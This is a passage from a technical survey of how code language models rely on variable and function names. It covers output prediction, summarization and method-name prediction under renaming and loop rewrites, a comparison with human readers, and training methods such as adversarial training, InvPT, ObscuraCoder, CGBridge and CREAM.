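Predicting a program's output is harder, because the model has to follow values through many steps. In 2025, Le and colleagues gave models a program and a test call and asked what the call would return. In their first experiment, removing the names lowered the share of correct predictions from 85.7 to 76.1 percent on ClassEval classes and from 85.4 to 71.2 percent on LiveCodeBench competition programs. They don't say which model produced these figures. The drop can't come from losing information about the program's purpose, since the code determines every output.

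They then tested four models on the more complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Original | Placeholder | Look-alike | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
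| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

In the tests by Shen and colleagues, misleading names always did the most damage to summaries. Here, look-alike strings did the most damage to every model, and misleading names barely affected GPT-4o. On this task, the models apparently had more trouble with the form of the names than with false meanings. Look-alike strings are unfamiliar and hard to tell apart, and confusing two variables makes a program hard to follow, even for a person with pencil and paper.

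The pattern on ClassEval was less regular. Placeholders hurt GPT-4o the most, misleading names hurt Qwen3-Coder the most, and look-alike strings hurt the other two the most. With 37 programs, each program accounts for 2.7 points, so small differences mean little.

### Testing for recall

Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names helped models reproduce outputs from their training data. They wrote new inputs that changed the programs' outputs, leaving out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true and false. Then they counted how often a model still gave the old output. With the original names, GPT-4o did this on 13 of the competition programs. The number fell to 5 with look-alike strings and 2 with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick's count fell from 9 to 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output on these programs.

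The prompt didn't contain the old outputs, so recall is the most likely source of these answers. But recall probably explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Misleading names removed nearly all of GPT-4o's recalled answers, yet its accuracy on the original questions fell by only 0.6 points. If much of its original score had come from recall, the misleading names should have lowered that score noticeably.

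### A task where renaming did no harm

Demirtaş, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Planning Feedback for Open-Ended Programming Exercises with LLMs*, asked models which common plans a student's Python program used. The nine plans included counting items, adding up a total and searching for the first match. The table gives the models' F1 scores before and after the researchers replaced the students' names with placeholders such as `var1`. F1 combines the share of a program's plans that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

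| Method | Programs that passed all tests | Programs that passed some tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.837 → 0.842 | 0.760 → 0.754 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 → 0.836 | 0.603 → 0.650 |
| CodeBERT with nearest neighbours | 0.650 → 0.530 | 0.514 → 0.368 |

The last method represented each program as a CodeBERT embedding and copied the labels of the most similar instructor solutions. Renaming lowered its performance, which shows that the identifier names students chose contained useful clues. GPT-4o didn't need those clues, and the unfamiliar placeholders didn't lower its performance.

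Demirtaş and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger models classify programs by structure rather than by surface cues such as keywords. Their experiment shows that structure was sufficient when the names were missing, but not that the models ignore names when they are present. They tested no misleading names, which a model might follow even if it doesn't need names. GPT-4o did lose 7 points when Le and colleagues replaced the names in competition programs with placeholders, but calculating the exact output of a complex program requires much more precision than recognizing a counting loop in a beginner's exercise.

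### Human readers of renamed code

Human performance is a useful comparison because we wouldn't expect a model to recover information that a competent programmer can't. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the outputs of short Python and JavaScript functions. Each student answered 12 questions in at most 75 minutes, using only pencil and paper.

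The functions came in five versions: the original, one with uninformative names, one with misleading names, one with altered control flow, and one with both uninformative names and altered control flow. The control-flow change split the code into blocks and used artificial constructs to decide which block ran next, so it was much more disruptive than replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop. In 2026, Le and colleagues gave the same functions to seven small language models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the students and the two best models.

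| Version | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5 | 63.8 | 45.0 |
| Uninformative names | 38.7 | 64.2 | 44.0 |
| Misleading names | 38.0 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
| Altered control flow | 34.2 | 57.0 | 37.6 |
| Uninformative names and altered control flow | 31.1 | 56.2 | 33.0 |

Uninformative names hardly affected the students or these two models. Misleading names lowered the models' scores by 11 to 12 points and the students' by only 2.4. This suggests that people are better at disregarding a misleading name, but the evidence is weak. The students gave between 106 and 131 answers per version, so a difference between versions has to be about 12 points to stand out from chance, and a drop in the students' scores as large as the models' could have gone undetected.

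When the variables were given uninformative names, the students' accuracy fell from 43 to 21 percent in JavaScript but rose from 38 to 53 percent in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names had encouraged hasty guesses. The Python gain could also be chance, since each group had only about 60 answers. Even the "original" functions had the neutral name `myFunct`, because a descriptive name could have given the answer away. The study therefore did not test the loss of a function name, which has the largest effect on summaries.

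The students spent about 140 seconds on an original function and about a minute longer on the altered versions. With misleading names, their correct answers took longer than their incorrect ones, possibly because successful readers stopped to check the names against the code. On a larger set of programs, however, Le and colleagues found that the models' correct answers involved almost the same amount of written reasoning with misleading names as with uninformative ones.

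They also checked whether models and students failed on the same tasks. The rank correlation between model and student accuracy, where 1 would mean exactly the same order of difficulty, was 0.30 to 0.47 for the four models with special training in step-by-step reasoning and 0.02 to 0.10 for the other three. So the reasoning models shared some of the students' difficulties, although two of them answered only about 5 percent of the questions correctly.

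### Why a small loop effect is ambiguous

In most of the experiments so far, loop rewrites lowered scores less than renaming did. The models may have learned that the original and rewritten loops do the same thing. They may instead have based their output on the names rather than the loop, and the rewrite leaves the names almost unchanged. The scores may also be too coarse to reflect the change, since a loop header makes up only a small share of the tokens.

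In a side experiment, Shen and colleagues moved tokens to random places in the code and asked GPT-3.5-turbo for summaries. Its ROUGE-L score fell only from 18.75 to 17.80 when they shuffled half of the tokens, and to 15.04 when they shuffled all of them. Intact code with placeholder names scored 14.97, about the same as the fully shuffled code. A score this insensitive to code structure can't show that the model understood a program's loops.

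An experimenter can separate these possibilities by making harmful edits, which change behaviour and should therefore change the answer, as well as harmless ones. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*, built a framework called EMPICA for this comparison. For *n* programs, with answers *o* before the edit and *o*′ after it, the two measures are:

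robustness = (1/*n*) × Σ similarity(*o*, *o*′), for harmless edits

sensitivity = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ similarity(*o*, *o*′), for harmful edits

The similarity between a model's summaries after harmless edits and the difference between them after harmful edits should both be close to 1. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and three open models with about 7 billion parameters: Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and MagicCoder. Each model wrote solutions to the HumanEval problems in Java and Python, then summarized its own code before and after each edit. The average similarity, measured with embeddings, was about 0.9 after both kinds of edit, so the difference after harmful edits was only about 0.1.

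The detailed figures for DeepSeek-Coder on Java show why a loop result needs this control. For method-name prediction, the last column is the share of programs where the model proposed the same name before and after the edit.

| Edit | Changes behaviour? | Similarity of summaries | Same method name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange `for` and `while` | No | 0.95 | 72% |
| Swap `if` and `else` | No | 0.94 | 80% |
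| Reorder parameters | No | 0.93 | 72% |
| Rename variables | No | 0.88 | 34% |
| Negate a condition | Yes | 0.94 | 45% |
| Remove a condition | Yes | 0.88 | 39% |
| Replace an arithmetic operator | Yes | 0.92 | 49% |
| Delete an assignment | Yes | 0.91 | 51% |

The similarity of 0.95 after the loop exchange is weak evidence of understanding, because negating a condition, which can reverse what a program does, gave 0.94. Renaming variables changed the summaries as much as removing a condition did. The difference between edits was clearer in the predicted method names. The loop exchange left 72 percent of them unchanged and the negated condition only 45 percent, so the model did respond to behaviour on that task. But harmless renaming changed more predicted names than any harmful edit.

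The following Java method is one of the harmful versions, in which the researchers negated both conditions of a test for prime numbers:

```java
public static boolean isPrime(long n) {
    if (!(n < 2)) {
        return false;
    }
    for (long i = 2; i * i <= n; i++) {
        if (!(n % i == 0)) {
            return false;
        }
    }
    return true;
}
```

The first condition now returns false for every number from 2 upwards. For smaller numbers, none of which is prime, the loop never runs and the method returns true. Code Llama still described the method as a test for primes and incorrectly stated that it returns false for numbers below 2.

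The method name `isPrime` and the familiar shape of the algorithm were both still visible, so the example can't show whether the model relied on the name or recalled a very common function. Repeating it with a placeholder name would help. A programmer might reasonably describe the code's purpose by calling it a broken prime test, but the model's summary is still wrong because it misstates what the code returns.

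The average sensitivity of 0.1 is harder to interpret than this example. The embeddings of "returns true if the number is prime" and "returns true if the number is not prime" can be very close, so the models may have responded to more harmful edits than the measure detected. A better test would have people or unit tests check each statement in the summary. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

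### Telling harmless edits from harmful ones

Saghatchian and colleagues tested this directly on newer models. They gave a model two versions of a short Python program that differed by one to five edits. The harmless edits included renaming a variable to `VAR_0` and turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. The harmful ones included swapping plus and minus, or "and" and "or". The model had to determine whether the two versions behaved the same. In a second task, all the pairs behaved differently, and the model had to identify the edit responsible. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and contained one example.

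| Model | Same behaviour or not? | Which edit changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7 | 93.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.5 | 61.1 |

The two strongest models, both from 2025, almost never classified a renamed variable or a rewritten loop as a change in behaviour. Mistral-Small usually detected that something had changed but often attributed the change to the wrong edit. GPT-4.1-nano answered "different" so often that it was right about only 12 percent of the pairs that behaved the same. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test that included only edits that changed behaviour.

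Step-by-step reasoning made a large difference. Without it or the example, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 88.0 percent on the first task and 43.5 percent on the second. A model may therefore be able to check code carefully but not do so when it writes a one-line summary. The comparison task also makes checking easier because the model sees both versions and the prompt asks about behaviour, whereas a summarizer sees only one version and usually gets no warning that a name might be false.

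### Evidence that models learn structure

None of this means that models learn only names. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, found evidence of structural learning even in small models from before the current generation. Their method hides one comparison operator and asks the model to fill the gap:

```java
if (a ? b) { return true; }  else { return false; }
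if (a ? b) { return false; } else { return true; }
```

If the surrounding method tests whether two values are equal, the missing operator is `==` in the first line and `!=` in the second. Both lines contain the same words, so a model has to use the order of the branches to get both right. A model that always predicts the more common operator would get one of them wrong.

The researchers applied this swap to 1,425 Java examples. GraphCodeBERT, which was trained with information about how values flow between variables, filled in both versions correctly in 65.2 percent of cases. CodeBERT did so in 59.0 percent, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on ordinary text, in only 1.9 percent. In a thousand simulations, guessing according to how often each operator occurs never exceeded 38 percent accuracy on single gaps.

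Giving the local variables uninformative names lowered GraphCodeBERT's share of correct pairs only from 65.2 to 64.6 percent, so this ability hardly depended on variable names. On an easier rewrite, which changed `low <= high` to `high >= low`, the same renaming lowered the share from 90.7 to 86.1 percent.

GraphCodeBERT still did better on familiar conditions. It got both forms of a condition right 84.9 percent of the time when both occurred in the training data, and 53.1 percent of the time when neither did. Recall of the exact condition can't explain the successes in the second group. The model's embeddings gave similar evidence. Ahmed and colleagues compared each original program with two edited versions, both with the branches swapped. One also corrected the operator, which preserved the behaviour. The other kept the old operator, so it had more text in common with the original but behaved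 differently. On average, the embedding of the version with the same behaviour was closer to that of the original.

Filling in one of six operators requires less understanding than explaining a whole function. In the EMPICA experiments, models did badly when Nguyen and colleagues asked them to list which statements depend on a condition and which depend on a value from another statement. The best F1 score was 0.55 for conditions and 0.07 for values. These low scores don't contradict the operator results, because a model might use such relations without being able to list them.

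In the summarization tests by Shen and colleagues, GraphCodeBERT lost about half of its ROUGE-L score when given misleading names. The model can thus use structure to choose an operator and still follow names when it writes a summary. The version that wrote summaries was further trained on functions and their descriptions, which often share words with the function name. That training may have rewarded it for relying on names, even where its earlier training had taught it something about the code.

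## Training and input changes that reduce the effect

Researchers have tried to reduce models' reliance on names by changing the training data, the input or how the model combines evidence. Each method requires extra computation and may also lower scores on ordinary code, where names usually match what the code does.

### Training against the most harmful rewrite

The simplest remedy is data augmentation, which adds a randomly rewritten copy of each program to the training data and keeps the correct answer the same. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, compared it with adversarial training, which looks for the rewrite that currently hurts the model most and trains on that. If *L* is the loss, a number that measures the model's error, adversarial training looks for the weights *w* that give

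min over *w* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *q* of *L*(*w*, *q*(*x*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a program, *y* is the correct answer and *q*(*x*) is the program after the rewrites *q*. Trying every possible new name would take far too long, so the researchers approximated the search:

1. Before training, they applied eight kinds of rewrite to every program and left a hole wherever a rewrite needed a new name or text.
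2. They filled each hole with the word likely to raise the loss most. The gradient, which shows how small changes to the input affect the loss, gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary at once.
3. For each batch of programs, they chose the kind of rewrite with the highest loss.
4. They updated the weights using a mixture of the loss on the original programs (40 percent) and on the rewritten ones (60 percent).

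Three of the rewrites rename a variable, parameter or field. The others insert dead code or a `print` statement, wrap the method in error handling, replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent expression, or unroll a `while` loop by copying its body so that one pass runs separately. None converts between `for` and `while` loops. The added `print` statement changes the program's output.

The experiments tested method-name prediction with code2seq and a simpler recurrent network that reads code as a sequence of word pieces. The table gives F1 scores on CodeSearchNet before and after an attack that picks the most harmful single rewrite for each function.

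| Training | Sequence model, Java | code2seq, Java | Sequence model, Python | code2seq, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3 → 17.2 | 39.2 → 19.6 | 28.9 → 16.2 | 37.4 → 21.0 |
| Augmentation | 32.6 → 21.4 | 39.4 → 19.7 | 29.8 → 20.9 | 36.8 → 20.8 |
| Adversarial | 37.8 → 32.8 | 40.6 → 27.5 | 36.2 → 32.2 | 37.3 → 23.8 |

Augmentation barely helped code2seq. Adversarial training helped both code2seq and the sequence model, but it helped the sequence model much more. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that code2seq remains vulnerable because a single rewrite can alter many of the tree paths it reads.

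Across four datasets and two models, adversarial training raised the score on unchanged programs in seven of eight cases and lowered it by 0.1 points in the other. Its main drawback was the computation it required. Filling the holes in ten rewritten versions of 20,000 functions took about two hours for code2seq, and the researchers cut each training set from more than 400,000 functions to 150,000 to make the experiments feasible.

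Unrolling `while` loops on its own did not change the sequence model's average score, but it made other rewrites more harmful when combined with them. Testing rewrites one at a time can therefore miss some of their effect. The average also includes methods with no `while` loop to unroll.

### Pre-training on equivalent programs

Adversarial training has to be repeated for every task. He and colleagues instead changed the pre-training, so that any later task could benefit. Their method, InvPT, continues the training of small existing models such as CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which turn a program into an embedding. It makes new versions of Java and Python functions by renaming all variables to random strings, exchanging `for` and `while` loops (in Java only), reversing `if` statements or rewriting increments. The model then learns to give versions of the same function similar embeddings. For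 a program with embedding *zᵢ*, the loss is

−(1/|*P*|) × Σ over *p* in *P* of log [ exp(*zᵢ* · *zₚ* / τ) / Σ over *j* ≠ *i* of exp(*zᵢ* · *zⱼ* / τ) ]

*P* is the set of other versions of that program in the same batch, and τ is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as *zᵢ* moves closer to the embeddings of the versions in *P* and away from those of other programs. The model is also trained to fill in hidden tokens, as in its original training.

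He and colleagues tested the models on clone detection (finding other programs that solve the same problem) and on classifying programs by problem. They applied all the rewrites available for each language at once. On Java clone detection, GraphCodeBERT's score fell from 82.2 to 53.5 without InvPT and from 84.4 to 62.3 with it. Across all models and datasets, InvPT recovered a median of 29.6 percent of the drop in clone detection and 8.7 percent in classification. InvPT lowered scores on unchanged code in only two of 32 comparisons, by at most 0.3 points. Its extra training took about 80 GPU-hours per model.

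He and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to comparing embeddings. For CodeBERT, however, training on the hidden-token task alone, with both original and rewritten code, produced slightly more than half of the average gain on rewritten clone-detection tests. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

These models do not write summaries or completions. A completer's output should change to match the rewrite of its input. He et al. state this goal as *g*(*T*(*x*)) = *M*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* is the model, *T* is the rewrite and *M* is the matching change to the output. If *T* renames `total` to `var0`, *M* makes the same replacement in the completion. He et al. leave training for this goal to future work.

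In *ObscuraCoder*, Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code and to translate between original and obfuscated source files in both directions. They made about 55 million pairs of these files in seven programming languages, replacing up to 90 percent of the names with placeholders such as `VAR_0` and `FUNC_0`. In about a quarter of the pairs, they also hid the names of imported libraries, so the obfuscated code would no longer run. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes on the same number of tokens, 272 billion, with more ordinary code in place of the obfuscated code.

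The table shows pass rates for the largest models, which have 2.8 billion parameters. The last column shows a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model, which was trained in the ordinary way on about seven times as many tokens. All rows except the first use the rewritten HumanEval problems from *ReCode*.

| Test | Ordinary training | ObscuraCoder | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged Python problems (MultiPL-E) | 19.2 | 26.3 | 28.9 |
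| Exchange `for` and `while` | 34.1 | 44.9 | 51.8 |
| Rename one variable, natural name | 36.0 | 45.0 | 55.1 |
| Rename one variable, `VAR_0` | 15.0 | 23.3 | 49.4 |
| Rename one variable, random string | 25.8 | 38.1 | 42.9 |

Training on obfuscated code improved every score, including the score on unchanged problems. It also slightly improved summaries of code changes, raising their ROUGE-L score from 35.1 to 36.6.

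The model's pass rate rose by about a third on problems with exchanged loops and by slightly more on unchanged problems, so the higher scores on rewritten code may reflect better coding in general rather than less sensitivity to rewriting. The two increases are not directly comparable, because only the rewritten problems include the first half of a solution.

Surprisingly, ObscuraCoder scored 48 percent lower with `VAR_0` than with a natural name, even though it had seen that exact placeholder throughout its training. The ordinary model scored 58 percent lower, while DeepSeek-Coder, which had much more ordinary training, scored only 10 percent lower. One possible cause of ObscuraCoder's drop is that the researchers' tokenizer has a special token for `VAR_0`, which a model may not treat like an ordinary name.

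Paul and colleagues also continued training a finished ordinary model on obfuscated pairs. Its combined score on *ReCode*'s syntax rewrites rose only from 26.2 to 26.9, while ObscuraCoder scored 36.0. They conclude that models need obfuscated code early in training. But the finished model was trained on only 8 billion tokens of it, compared with 88 billion for ObscuraCoder, so the amount may matter as much as the timing.

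### Resistance to unfamiliar rewrites

A model that has learned to handle certain rewrites may still fail on others. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on one rewrite at a time and then attacked with five in a row. On Java, the attack reduced the sequence model's F1 score to 9.8 after ordinary training, but only to 29.7 after adversarial training. The attack tried ten random sequences of rewrites for each function. When it tried 50, the adversarially trained model's score fell to 27.4.

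Those sequences combined the eight rewrites the model had trained on. He et al. also tested new combinations of familiar rewrites, and they claim resistance only to that family of rewrites. But they found that InvPT improved clone detection on rewritten C++ by 3.4 to 5.8 points, even though its rewritten training code was all Java and Python.

A direct test would train a model on some kinds of rewrite, such as renamed identifiers and reversed `if` statements, and evaluate it only on a kind left out of training, such as exchanged loops. ObscuraCoder comes closest, since its training changed only names, but its gain on exchanged loops cannot be separated from its general improvement.

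### Adding the program's structure to the input

Chen and colleagues gave models a graph of each program along with its text. The nodes of the graph are pieces of code, and its edges show the grammar, the order in which statements run and the flow of values between variables. Their method, CGBridge, has three training stages:

1. A small graph network learns to represent programs by practising on about 270,000 graphs, without descriptions.
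2. A separate module, the bridge, learns to match each graph with its code.
3. The bridge learns to turn each graph into 32 vectors, which go in front of the prompt as if they were tokens. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

The table shows a judge model's ratings, from 0 to 4, of summaries that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote before and after the researchers randomized the function and variable names. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small set of added weights.

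| Version | Original names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.78 | 2.71 | −2.5% |
| Fine-tuned on text with LoRA | 2.83 | 2.40 | −15.2% |
| Graph written out as text in the prompt | 2.96 | 2.13 | −28.4% |
| CGBridge | 3.23 | 3.22 | −0.3% |

CGBridge was the most stable version, but its advantage was much smaller over the model before fine-tuning than over LoRA, because the model before fine-tuning lost only 2.5 percent. Fine-tuning on text apparently made the model rely more on names. CGBridge's clearer benefit is that its summaries scored higher with both kinds of name.

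The experiment also cannot show that the model used structure in place of names, because the graph's nodes hold pieces of the source code, including identifiers. Renaming therefore changed the graph as well as the text. If the judge read the renamed code, it may have helped keep the scores stable, since random names made judges more lenient in the tests described earlier.

CGBridge took about 371 milliseconds to produce a summary, compared with 299 for the unmodified model and 1,463 with LoRA. The comparison with LoRA exaggerates CGBridge's advantage, because developers can normally merge LoRA's added weights into the model and avoid most of the delay. CGBridge also needs parseable code, which is a problem for code completion on unfinished programs.

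Shen and colleagues tried to reduce models' reliance on names by prompting and fine-tuning. They tracked the gap between naming schemes as well as overall scores, since a method that raises every score equally leaves the gap unchanged. The gap persisted under every method they tried. They chose typical methods to see how easily the reliance could be suppressed, not to find the strongest defence, and they do not claim that every method would fail. Their result is evidence against simple fixes such as asking a model to ignore names. It is consistent with the gains from InvPT, which also left most of the drop in place.

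### Repairing names before the model reads them

A tool can replace poor names before the model reads the code, which leaves the model unchanged. The tool has to identify the poor names, propose better ones based on how the code uses each variable, and rename every occurrence using the checks described in the second section. A completion tool also has to record the changes so that it can restore the programmer's names in the finished code. Because good names can stay, the model's performance on ordinary code should drop little.

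ObscuraCoder is trained on a similar task, translating obfuscated code back into the original. DOBF, an older training method, teaches a model to produce only the table of original names. Paul and colleagues used both tasks for training and did not test whether restored names improve summaries.

A repair tool can replace a placeholder with a misleading name, which usually harms the summary more than the placeholder would. For `return para0 * 1.2`, it might propose `price` and `add_tax` when the function converts gallons. A fair test would take functions whose original names are known, replace those names with placeholders, repair them, and compare the summaries of all three versions. It should also count how often a repaired name leads to a false summary, because an average score could hide these cases.

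### Giving names less weight

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tried to keep the useful information in names and remove the misleading information. In their example, a model named a sorting function correctly, but proposed `open` after the variable `arr` was renamed to `f`, perhaps because `f` often stands for a file in functions named `open`.

Their method, CREAM, runs the same model on three versions of the input: the code without its identifiers, the identifiers alone, and the complete code. Each run gives every possible answer a score, and during training the model learns from all three. At prediction time, CREAM reduces the score from the identifiers alone:

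final score = *Z*(code without names) + *Z*(complete code) + (1 − α) × *Z*(names alone)

The constant α lies between 0 and 1. The following invented scores show how it can change the answer.

| Answer | Code without names | Complete code | Names alone | Total, α = 0 | Total, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sort` | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| `open` | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

With α = 0, the misleading name wins. With α = 0.6, `sort` wins, although names still contribute through the complete code.

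Gao and colleagues tested CREAM on function naming in six programming languages, replacing each identifier in the test code with another from the dataset. CREAM raised CodeBERT's average F1 score on the renamed code from 17.9 to 26.1, closing about a third of the gap with ordinary code. The average score on ordinary code fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.5, but the losses were larger in the two languages with the least training data, from 29.6 to 27.1 in JavaScript and from 32.0 to 30.5 in Ruby. These figures are the best of three runs. CREAM doesn't enlarge the model, but the model has to run three times for each prediction.

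Much of CREAM's benefit came from its training. On PHP, CodeBERT scored 23.4 on renamed code without CREAM, 31.3 with CREAM's training alone, and 35.8 with both the training and the subtraction.

Models do worse on ordinary code when α gives names too little weight. As α rose from 0 to 1, scores on renamed code kept improving, but scores on ordinary code peaked at around 0.6 and then fell. No single value was best for both, so Gao and colleagues chose a compromise between 0.4 and 0.8 for each dataset. Results were much worse when they replaced all identifiers with placeholders, which lowered the F1 score for function naming by 13 percent in Java and 30 percent in Python.

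InvPT could cause a similar loss in a summarizer. If a model gave a function exactly the same embedding before and after its names were replaced with random strings, the embedding could not contain information found only in the names. This would hardly affect clone detection, because the rest of the code usually determines which problem a program solves. A summary often has to state the code's purpose as well, so anyone who adapts the method should also test summaries of ordinary code.

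Pairing the placeholder version of `add_tax` with the description "Add sales tax to a price" in a training set rewards the model for guessing. Training on many such pairs could make summaries more stable but also more likely to state a purpose that the code does not support. A vaguer description would avoid this.
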